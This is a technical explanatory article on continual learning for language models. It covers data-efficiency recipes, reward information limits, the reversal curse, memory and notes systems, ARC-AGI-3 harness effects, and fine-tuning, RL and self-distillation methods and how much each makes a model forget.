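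Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, making more passes over the data or adding parameters eventually led to overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, solved this, and larger models again did better than smaller ones. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

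The researchers then trained an ensemble, a group of models with different random starts whose predictions are averaged. This may work because a single model tends to learn only one of several useful clues in the text, and different models learn different ones. By extending their curves to unlimited model size and ensemble size, the researchers estimated a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.43 for weight decay alone and 3.75 for standard training. Standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. The best ensemble they actually trained had five models and matched standard training on 3.75 times as much text.

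An ensemble of eight models also takes eight times as much compute to run. To avoid this, the researchers had eight small models generate text, then trained one new model of the same small size on a mix of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest in data efficiency. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. Some tracks have time limits, and one has almost none. The first entry in February 2026 had a loss of 3.402, and averaging eight models lowered it to 3.264 the next day. In March, training each model partly to match the predictions of the previous one lowered the record from 3.166 to 3.126. Q Labs also announced "10x data efficiency" that month. By late April the record was 3.001, after 68 hours of training on 32 processors.

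In June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a cheaper way to build an ensemble:

1. They raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles within one training run, and saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle.
2. After the first few cycles, they trained each new copy partly to match the predictions of the one before it.
3. They used a small amount of held-back text to decide how much weight each copy should get in the average.

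With 256 passes over the text in total, this gave a loss of 3.003, compared with 3.048 for eight separately trained models. Leaving out the second step gave 3.028, so that step accounts for a little over half of the improvement. Increasing the total to 960 passes lowered the loss only to 2.987. These numbers come from single training runs, although the researchers say repeat runs differed by only about 0.001.

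The published multipliers look as though they belong on one scale, but they don't:

| Method | Training text | Compared with | Equivalent increase in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large model with strong weight decay | 200 million tokens | Tuned standard training | 2.1 times |
| Average of five large models | 200 million | Tuned standard training | 3.75 times |
| Unlimited ensemble of unlimited models (extrapolated) | 200 million | Tuned standard training | 5.2 times |
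| Extra training on partly hidden text | 200–400 million | Strong weight decay | 1.3 times |
| Slowrun ensemble, March 2026 | 100 million | Nanochat reference models | 10 times |
| q0 with 960 passes | 100 million | Nanochat reference models | 12.9 times |

Nanochat, a public recipe for training small models, is an easier baseline to beat. On the scale that Mandal and colleagues use, the first Slowrun entry would already be about 3.9 times more efficient than Nanochat, so the table does not show a rise from 5 to 13 in a year.

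The rows also can't be multiplied together, because methods can help less in combination than they do separately. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of varying the training text: replacing 5% of the input tokens with random ones, reading half of the sequences backwards, and sometimes training the model to predict a token further ahead than the next. Separately, these lowered the loss by 0.103, 0.105 and 0.145, a total of 0.353, but together they lowered it by only 0.210. Some pairs interfered with each other. Replacing 15% of the tokens was the best single method, but adding the look-ahead task removed nearly all of its benefit, and a final stage of training at a falling learning rate recovered only part of that benefit.

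Different remedies can fix the same problem. Diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words, had seemed to cope much better with repeated text than ordinary models. Xu and colleagues reproduced this with the usual weight decay, getting a loss of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With strong weight decay, the loss was 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one, so most of the apparent advantage came from comparing against a poorly tuned ordinary model. Hiding words still helped when they trained ordinary models that way with strong weight decay, but only by the factor of 1.3 shown in the table.

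So far these methods seem to move the scaling curve without making it steeper. Kim and colleagues found almost the same exponent for all three of their recipes, so a better recipe reduces the data needed by a fixed factor at every scale, but each further halving of the error still takes the same enormous multiple of data. The experiments are also small. More importantly for continual learning, the methods train on a whole collection of text that the developer can go through dozens or hundreds of times, rather than on a single explanation from a user.

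### How little a pass or fail tells the model

Reinforcement learning has a different bottleneck. Suppose that a model attempts a programming task and a checker reports only whether the program works. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in that report is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p)

The average information from a pass/fail result reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model passes half the time. When the model passes 1 attempt in 100, the average is 0.08 bits, so even an ideal learner would need more than 12 attempts, on average, to gain one bit. The rare success provides 6.6 bits, but each of the 99 failures provides only about 0.014 bits because failure was already very likely.

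Real training methods don't reach this limit. In a common one, the model attempts a task several times and learns from how each attempt's score compares with the group average. If the model succeeds 1 time in 100, all the attempts in a group of eight fail 92% of the time. They then have the same score, so the comparison gives no gradient and the model learns nothing from attempts that may each be thousands of tokens long. A written solution, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token.

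A developer can avoid much of this waste by choosing tasks that the model passes about half the time. But a deployed model has to work on whatever tasks its users give it, and many users never report whether the answer worked.

The limit applies only to the reward, and a model could learn more from an attempt than whether it passed. An error message that names the faulty line contains far more than one bit, and a model can often use it for its next try within the session. Training on pass or fail alone discards this information. A few bits can also be enough if pretraining has already taught the model most of the skill and the reward only has to reinforce one of its existing habits. Better methods can also reduce the number of trials needed. Agents that combine several techniques have learned many Atari games from about two hours of play.

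### Facts that a model can recite but not use

How many times a model must see a new fact in training depends on what counts as knowing it. In 2023 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested the models on the other half. When each person had a single biography, repeated in the same words, the models memorised the text but answered only about 10% of the questions. When each person had five versions, with different wording and sentence order, the models answered about 97%.

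Training a model on many wordings of a fact doesn't ensure that it can recall the fact in reverse. The same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described this failure as the reversal curse. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts linking a name to a description, such as the film a person had directed, using 30 wordings of each fact. When the description came first in every wording, the model could supply the name from the description 97% of the time, but it was almost always wrong when given the name and asked for the description. In a related test, the right name was no more likely than one picked at random.

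The gradient step explains much of why neural networks need so many examples. Training on "the director of this film is Anna" raises the probability of "Anna" after the film's title, but the update is not calculated to make the title more likely after "Anna". The network has to learn that as a separate prediction, even though a person would treat both as the same fact.

A model has no such trouble if the sentence is in its context window. In a 2025 paper, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either as fine-tuning data or as text in its context. Several of the tests used nonsense words so that the model couldn't rely on what it already knew. On simple reversals, it was nearly perfect with the material in context and close to zero after fine-tuning. Learning in context also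 tended to work better for logical deductions.

The advantage did not hold everywhere, since fine-tuning could handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger set of related ones. The comparison also favours the context window because it covers only material that fits there, and a year of an office's correspondence might not. Still, the comparison suggests that models can draw these conclusions but that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use this ability.

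Lampinen and colleagues therefore had the model draw the conclusions before fine-tuning. They put the training text in its context, asked it to rephrase the statements and infer what followed from them, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. On several tests, fine-tuning then did as well as in-context learning, and sometimes better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* counts this among the promising methods but warns that nobody can train a model on an unlimited number of synthetic documents.

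### Rewriting a document before training on it

The number of documents is a practical concern, as Zitong Yang, Neil Band and colleagues showed in *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024). They wanted to teach the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 the contents of 265 articles and stories. The set contains about 1.3 million tokens, which is tiny by pretraining standards, and many of its facts appear only once.

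In their method, EntiGraph, a language model first lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document. It then writes a new passage about how two of them are related in that document, and repeats this for many pairs and some groups of three. The number of possible passages grows quickly with the number of items, since 30 items make 435 pairs. A fact that the original mentions once then appears in many settings and in different orders, which is what the biography and reversal experiments suggest a network needs.

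From the 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million, about 350 times as much text. The researchers trained Llama on this text and tested it with multiple-choice questions about the documents, without showing it the documents. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 56%. Training on the original documents lowered accuracy slightly, to 38%, and training on plain paraphrases raised it only to 43%. GPT-4's own knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gain, because GPT-4 scored 51% on the same questions without the documents.

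EntiGraph can only rearrange what a document contains, and any mistakes in the generated passages become training data too. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic text, so each gain of the same size required more new text than the last. SEAL, a 2025 method, trains a model to write this kind of study material for itself instead of relying on a fixed prompt.

The same experiment also tested an alternative that takes less compute. The researchers left Llama's weights unchanged and had software fetch relevant passages into its context window. Llama then scored 60%, higher than the retrained model scored from memory. The retrained model scored 63% with the same software.

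## Learning from the context window and stored notes

Llama could answer questions about articles it had never trained on when the right passages were in its context window. It used those passages through attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the kind of network behind nearly all large language models) use earlier text.

### How a frozen model uses its context

In each attention layer, the model multiplies the vector that represents each token by three fixed matrices. The results are the token's query, key and value. A token's key determines which queries it matches, and its value is the information it passes on when it does. For each new token, the layer does the following:

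1. It takes the dot product of the new token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far, and divides it by the square root of d, the length of the key.
2. It turns these scores into shares aᵢ that add up to 1.
3. It multiplies each token's value vᵢ by its share and adds up the results.

As a formula:

output = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

If three tokens have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the attention and the other two about 11% each.

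This is enough to copy a pattern. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. (A head is one of several sets of query, key and value matrices that work in parallel in a layer.) After the word "Date:" on a fourth invoice, such a head could find the same word on the first three invoices and make the model more likely to use their date format. In-context learning must involve more than copying, since models also handle examples where there is nothing to copy.

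When the model reads the invoices, it adds keys and values to a store but doesn't change its weight matrices. Learning from context therefore can't overwrite old knowledge the way a gradient step can.

### What a million tokens cost

The model saves the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to calculate them again for every new one. This key-value cache keeps a detailed record of each token, but Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, note that its growth with every token makes it hard to extend indefinitely. Its size is

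bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The factor of 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. For a model with 60 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 245,760 bytes, or about 0.25 MB. A million tokens take 246 GB, which would fill the memory of three 80 GB Nvidia H100 processors and part of a fourth, before counting the model's weights. Every user with a session that long needs a separate cache.

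The example already uses grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache by having several query heads share the same keys and values. If the model had 64 query heads, each with its own keys and values, the cache would be eight times larger, or about 2 TB. Storing each number in one byte instead of two would halve the 246 GB to 123 GB. DeepSeek-V2, a 2024 model that also has 60 layers, uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the keys and values of each layer into 576 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, a million tokens take about 69 GB.

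Other designs limit how much of the past layers keep. With a sliding window, a layer keeps only the latest few thousand tokens. Hybrid models such as Jamba and Kimi Linear replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which have a fixed-size memory. If only 15 of the 60 layers in the example kept a full cache, the total cache would shrink to about 61 GB. A fixed-size memory has to compress its input, however, so it can lose details that a full cache would keep. Sparse attention, where the model attends to only some of the stored tokens, mainly saves computation and may not shrink the cache.

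At about four characters a token, a million tokens of text fit in 4 MB, roughly one sixty-thousandth of the size of the cache in the example. A provider can save the cache and load it again later, but *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that such a cache is tied to one model and hard to inspect or edit. Stored text still works after the developer replaces the model, which is a good reason to carry experience between sessions as text, even though the model has to read it again each time.

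### From one session to the next

Retrieval is the simplest way to bring stored text back. The harness cuts old conversations or documents into passages and uses a small network to turn each passage into a vector, called an embedding, that roughly represents its meaning. When a request arrives, the harness embeds the request, finds the passages with the closest vectors and puts them in the context window. This works less well when the useful passage doesn't resemble the request, for example when a user asks for a restaurant booking and the passage, from three months ago, is about an allergy.

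A model with a notes file has more control over what it keeps. It writes down what seems worth keeping and reads the file at the start of later work. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested a version called ICL Notepad, in which the model updates its notes at every turn and reads them on the next. Useful notes can contain facts or record that an approach failed.

Skill libraries store procedures, often as code. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft using GPT-4, wrote a short program for each new task, such as making a pickaxe. It ran the program in the game, used the error messages to fix it, and saved it with a description once it worked. Later it retrieved programs by their descriptions and combined them into longer ones, all with the model's weights unchanged.

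Mem0, a memory system from 2025, writes notes automatically. After each exchange, a language model reads the latest messages and a summary of the conversation, then extracts facts that might matter later. For each fact, the system finds the most similar stored memories and has the model add a new entry, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. If a user who said in March that she lived in Leeds mentions in June that she has moved to York, the system should update the old entry instead of storing both cities. To do this, the model must identify both statements as being about where she lives.

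These methods mostly store information about particular people and events. A developer can also use experience to improve the general instructions that a model receives. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by evolving prompts:

1. It runs a prompt on a few training tasks and records the whole attempt, including any error messages.
2. A language model reads the record, works out what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt.
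3. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool.
4. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from those that score best on at least one task in the larger set.

The last step lets the pool keep a prompt that is mediocre on average but unusually good at one kind of problem. GEPA also avoids losing some of the information that pass-or-fail learning discards, because the language model can use everything in the record. Agrawal and colleagues reported that GEPA got better results than a common reinforcement learning method with up to 35 times fewer attempts. But GEPA needs a set of tasks that it can run repeatedly, and a deployed assistant usually gets each request once.

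ACE, published by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues later in 2025, maintains a "playbook" of advice that can grow during use. A language model attempts the task in one call, draws lessons from the attempt in a second, and turns the lessons into short entries in a third. Ordinary code then adds the entries to the playbook. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often it has helped and how often it has done harm. The system also removes near-duplicates.

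ACE adds entries one by one to avoid rewriting the whole text. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model that rewrote its entire playbook at each step had built up 18,282 tokens of advice and scored 66.7%. At the next step it cut the playbook to 122 tokens, and its score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no playbook. ACE makes such a sudden loss much less likely, but it doesn't guarantee better results. In tests by Asawa and colleagues, both Mem0 and ACE did worse than keeping the full conversation in context.

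Commercial assistants use fairly simple versions of these methods. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages described ChatGPT's memory as including both a list of saved facts, which users could view and delete, and information drawn from past chats. Anthropic's documentation that year described an editable summary of past chats in the Claude app, with a separate summary for each project. Anthropic also offered developers a memory tool that let Claude read and write files on the developer's own system, and its coding agent, Claude Code, read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session. Google's Gemini could use past chats and a list of facts the user had asked it to save. The companies revise these features often, so the details may have changed. Saving a memory in these products did not change the model's weights, although a company might train a later model on the conversation if the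 user's settings allowed it.

Within a session, assistants also store text that users never see. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex keep the model's private reasoning as part of the conversation. When the conversation gets too long, they replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. Enabling these two settings helped a model learn much better.

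### Learning a new game in one session

The strongest evidence that learning within a session has improved comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ARC Prize released in March 2026. ARC Prize is a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded to measure progress towards general intelligence. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. Later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the test has 25 public games with 183 levels in total, 55 semi-private games for official tests and 55 private games for a competition.

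A high score requires finishing a game in few moves. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, focuses on action efficiency, which is the number of moves a player needs to solve a game it has never seen. The score compares an agent's moves on each level with a human baseline and imposes a quadratic penalty for extra moves. An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline on a level therefore gets about a quarter of the credit for it. Later levels count more toward the score.

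The baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. For each level, it is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It leaves out people who gave up, so 100% is well above what an ordinary person would score. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of learning from context because the model's weights stay the same throughout a game and the official test games are not public. A model that knows a game's rules by the fifth level must have worked them out during the session.

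Scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose quickly in 2026. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. On 24 July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

OpenAI had already found in July that the harness could greatly affect scores. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning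 retained and with compaction instead of the cut-off, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for managing context, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows ARC Prize's results for Astra at different reasoning settings, with the cost of each run rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

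| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Adapter, reasoning effort made little difference. Astra did better with the Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort, and at lower cost. At maximum effort with the Adapter, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

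Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which headlines often compared, come from different harnesses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Next Web acknowledges there that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a short time. Chollet accepts that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, but he considers this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize's testing policy is to publish the two kinds of result separately.

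For continual learning, the gap between Astra's two scores may be more informative than either score alone. The weights were the same, so the difference came from what the software kept from one move to the next. Astra's own notes were impressive. ARC Prize describes a compact notation the model invented during play, with entries such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the position of a control. But at the best setting for each harness, Astra still scored 37 points lower when it relied on those notes. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness differs from the conditions Astra was trained in. The Standard score is probably the better guide to what a notes file can do between sessions, because a new session usually starts without the old reasoning.

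Better use of context explains only part of the rise in scores. A model that explores more cleverly or plans further ahead also needs fewer moves, and it may have acquired those skills in training. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. The test also stops when the game ends, so a high score doesn't show that the model keeps what it learned.

Bedi (2026), in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, tried to make what agents learn in context last. His agents learned from manuals that other agents had written while playing the public games. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% using manuals from GPT-5.6. This score can't be compared with the official results, because the manuals gave away much of what a new player has to discover. Bedi was also promoting his company's software. Still, by reading the manuals, one company's model could use what a competitor's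 model had learned, which is much harder to do with weights.

### Where text falls short

Long contexts can make a model worse at finding what it needs. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. The model was right about 76% of the time when that document came first but only 54% when it was in the middle, slightly worse than with no documents. Later models do much better at simple searches, but harder ones were still a problem in 2025. When Ali Modarressi and colleagues asked questions that shared few words with the relevant passage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens. The October 2026 survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* still lists this decline as a limit, and says it depends on text length, the position of the evidence and task difficulty.

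The attention formula suggests one cause. A token with a score of 2 gets 79% of the attention when there are two irrelevant tokens with scores of 0. With 1,000 such irrelevant tokens, it gets 0.7% and would need a score of about 8.2 to get back to 79%. Training can teach a model to produce score differences this large, but every extra page of text makes this harder.

The usual answer is to put less in the context window. Retrieval fetches only a few passages, and compaction shortens the history. OpenAI's experiment supports this approach, since compaction let Sol score higher while writing less. The model can still miss something if the harness fetches the wrong passages, but a bigger window wouldn't necessarily help it find the right ones.

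Summaries lose detail, and nobody knows in advance which details will matter. An assistant might shorten a long conversation about travel to "prefers morning flights" and leave out that the user can't fly before noon on Mondays. If the original conversation has been deleted, that exception is lost. Keeping the full transcript on disk lets the assistant search it when the summary isn't enough, and the transcript takes up little space, as the 4 MB figure shows. But an assistant that has only seen "prefers morning flights" has no particular reason to search.

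Notes also go out of date. Asawa and colleagues tested this with a database of Amazon product reviews with deliberately confusing names and formats. For instance, prices were in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent had to answer 40 questions, with up to 15 exploratory queries for each, and earned more reward for using fewer. Good notes should let it answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the researchers renamed tables and changed the format of some columns, so part of what the agent had learned was no longer true. Across their tests, they often saw agents hold on to early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

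A false note is easy to delete once someone spots it. A harness can record when each note was written and where it came from, and an agent can run a quick check before relying on an old one. In the database example, one query would show whether a table still exists. These checks take up some of the time the notes were meant to save, so they make most sense for things that change often. They also don't help when the harness stops retrieving a correct note because newer ones rank above it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting".

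The hardest problem is that some skills can't be fully put into words. An experienced editor can tell that a paragraph sounds wrong for a magazine without being able to state the rule, and a list of style tips won't turn a novice into that editor. A model that writes down lessons from its own work has the same problem, because its notes can only contain the part of a skill that it can describe.

Notes can teach a model more when they include examples and code as well as rules. Fifty edited paragraphs may teach a model the magazine's style better than any description of it. Code can capture procedures that would be tedious to explain. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' movements.

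The fifty example paragraphs take up room in the context window every time the model edits something, and no existing program can test whether a paragraph sounds right. A developer who wants the model to judge this without rereading the examples has to train that judgement into the weights.

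## Writing new experience into the weights

A developer who wants to train an editor's judgement into a model could use the editor's own paragraphs or the model's attempts at editing, scored in some way. The developer can update every weight or only a small set. Both choices affect how much the model forgets.

### Demonstrations and rewards

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable:

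L_SFT = −E[log π(y|x)], with y taken from the demonstrations

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x, and E is the average over the training data. A person or another model wrote the answers, so they may be very different from what the model being trained would have written.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself:

L_RL = −E[A(x,y) · log π(y|x)], with y taken from the model

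A is the advantage, an answer's score minus the average for its group of attempts. If one of four attempts passes a test, that attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25, so training makes the passing attempt more probable and the others less probable. GRPO is a common algorithm that uses these group comparisons. This training is on-policy because the current model produces the data, whereas SFT is off-policy.

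*RL's Razor* compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with dozens of settings. It then tested the models' older abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning kept much more of their older abilities. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of those abilities.

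A small example shows why. Suppose a model gives three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are both correct. If it trains only on its own correct answers, it drops A and keeps B and C in their old ratio of 3 to 1. The new probabilities are 0, 0.75 and 0.25. Their KL divergence from the old ones is

0.75 · ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 · ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats

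(A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) Now suppose the demonstrations always say C. The probabilities become 0, 0 and 1, and the divergence is

1 · ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats

Both models now answer correctly every time, but the second has moved two and a half times as far from the original. For any model that always answers correctly, the divergence is −ln 0.4, where 0.4 is the original probability of a correct answer, plus a term that grows as the ratio of B to C departs from 3 to 1. The smallest possible divergence is therefore −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

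*RL's Razor* found that forgetting increases with this kind of distance, measured on prompts from the new task. Its fitted curves use the divergence in the other direction, which averages over the old model's answers. That version would be infinite in the example because the new models give A zero probability, but real training doesn't push probabilities to zero. If each model kept a 1% chance of every answer that training had removed, the distances would be 2.09 and 3.25 nats, so the order would be the same.

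The clearest evidence comes from a tiny network that learned to tell pictures of odd digits from pictures of even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a 4. The researchers measured how much the network forgot about classifying clothes. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

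When a small network was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels that would change it least, it forgot less than with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the choice of training answers matters more for forgetting than the algorithm. Developers can also measure how much a model changes during training without any old data.

The experiments covered one new task at a time, and the researchers say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. The advantage also depends on having several correct answers to choose from. If only one answer is right and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, any successful training has to move the model 6.9 nats. Many new facts are like this, and reinforcement learning is also very slow when successes are this rare.

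### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

A reward gives one number for a whole answer. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) popularised a method that gives one for every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each of the student's tokens. Training minimises

L = E[Σₜ log(π_student(yₜ) / π_teacher(yₜ))], with y taken from the student

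If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to the loss, while a token to which both gave the same probability adds nothing.

The teacher can be an earlier version of the same model, so the method can help repair forgetting. Thinking Machines, an AI company, trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. According to Yiran's notes on the company's post, the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 45%. With chat data mixed into the training, it scored 36% on the documents and 79% on instructions. The company then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher to restore the model's chat behaviour, and the scores rose to 41% and 83%. The company suggests alternating between learning and repair, but these results cover only one round.

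The method can also save compute. In Yiran's notes, a student that learned from a stronger teacher scored 70% on a mathematics competition with between a ninth and a thirtieth of the compute that SFT would have needed, depending on what one counts. The SFT figure is an extrapolation. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that, according to Qwen's developers, distillation took about a tenth of the processor hours of reinforcement learning, and that Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers for its Nemotron 3 Ultra. Those companies used distillation to build models before release, with teachers that already had the skills.

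The student has to keep generating new answers as its weights change. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on a fixed set of its own outputs, the model got worse at following instructions. The first few gradient steps changed the model slightly, so the stored outputs no longer quite matched what it would generate, and the mismatch grew as training continued.

### The model as its own teacher

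A deployed model often has no teacher that knows what its user has just explained. But it may be able to do the task with an example in its context. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to train the weights. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), works as follows:

1. The student sees only the question and writes an answer.
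2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees the question and a demonstration. It calculates probabilities for every token of the student's answer.
3. A gradient step moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a few per cent of the way towards the student's.

The objective is

L = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,c))

where x is the question and c the demonstration. In practice, the researchers got better results with the divergence in the opposite direction. They also found that training became unstable if the teacher copied the student immediately, and that a frozen teacher worked less well.

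The teacher is the same model given a demonstration, and its answers can be correct and still close to what the model would normally write. On a test of tool use, Qwen2.5 7B solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with one. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the original model, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on three new tasks, each learned by a separate copy of the 7B model, followed by the average score on six older tests. "Repair" is on-policy distillation from the original model after SFT.

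| Training | Science: new / old | Tool use: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT did better in every column, but the averages hide some forgetting. After the science training, its score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%, while SFT's fell to 35.3%. The comparison may put SFT at a disadvantage because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by accuracy on the new task. A lower learning rate might have preserved more of the old abilities, as it did in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

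In another experiment, one model learned the three skills in turn. With SFT it lost each skill as soon as it started on the next, while with SDFT it kept all three. This result is encouraging, but three tasks is a very short sequence.

The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after SDFT, 80% after SFT, and 9% after plain training on the articles. On questions that only implied the new facts, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. The researchers reported no forgetting scores for this test. SDFT also needed questions and answers that GPT-5 had written about the articles. When the teacher was given the article but not the answer, the student scored 75%.

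SDFT takes about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and four times the training time, because the model writes new answers during training. It also depends on how well the model learns from context. On the science task, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but was four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. SDFT couldn't easily turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length first. Some student models also began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", although they were given no such text.

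A related method learns from criticism. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call it self-distillation policy optimisation, or SDPO. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes one and is then told not to include n. SDPO puts this feedback in the model's context and recalculates the probability of each token in the original answer. The probability drops mainly at the part of the code that includes n, so the gradient step concentrates there. GRPO would have given every token in the answer the same blame. The loss is

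L = Σₜ KL(π(·|x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(·|x, f, y₍<t₎))

where f is the feedback and y₍<t₎ is the answer up to token t. If a task returns only pass or fail, SDPO uses a successful attempt as the feedback for failed ones.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 competition programming problems. Its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO matched GRPO's accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. The final test seems to have used the same 131 problems with additional checks, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do on new ones. On science and tool-use questions not used in training, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6% over two models, although GRPO scored higher in three of the ten comparisons.

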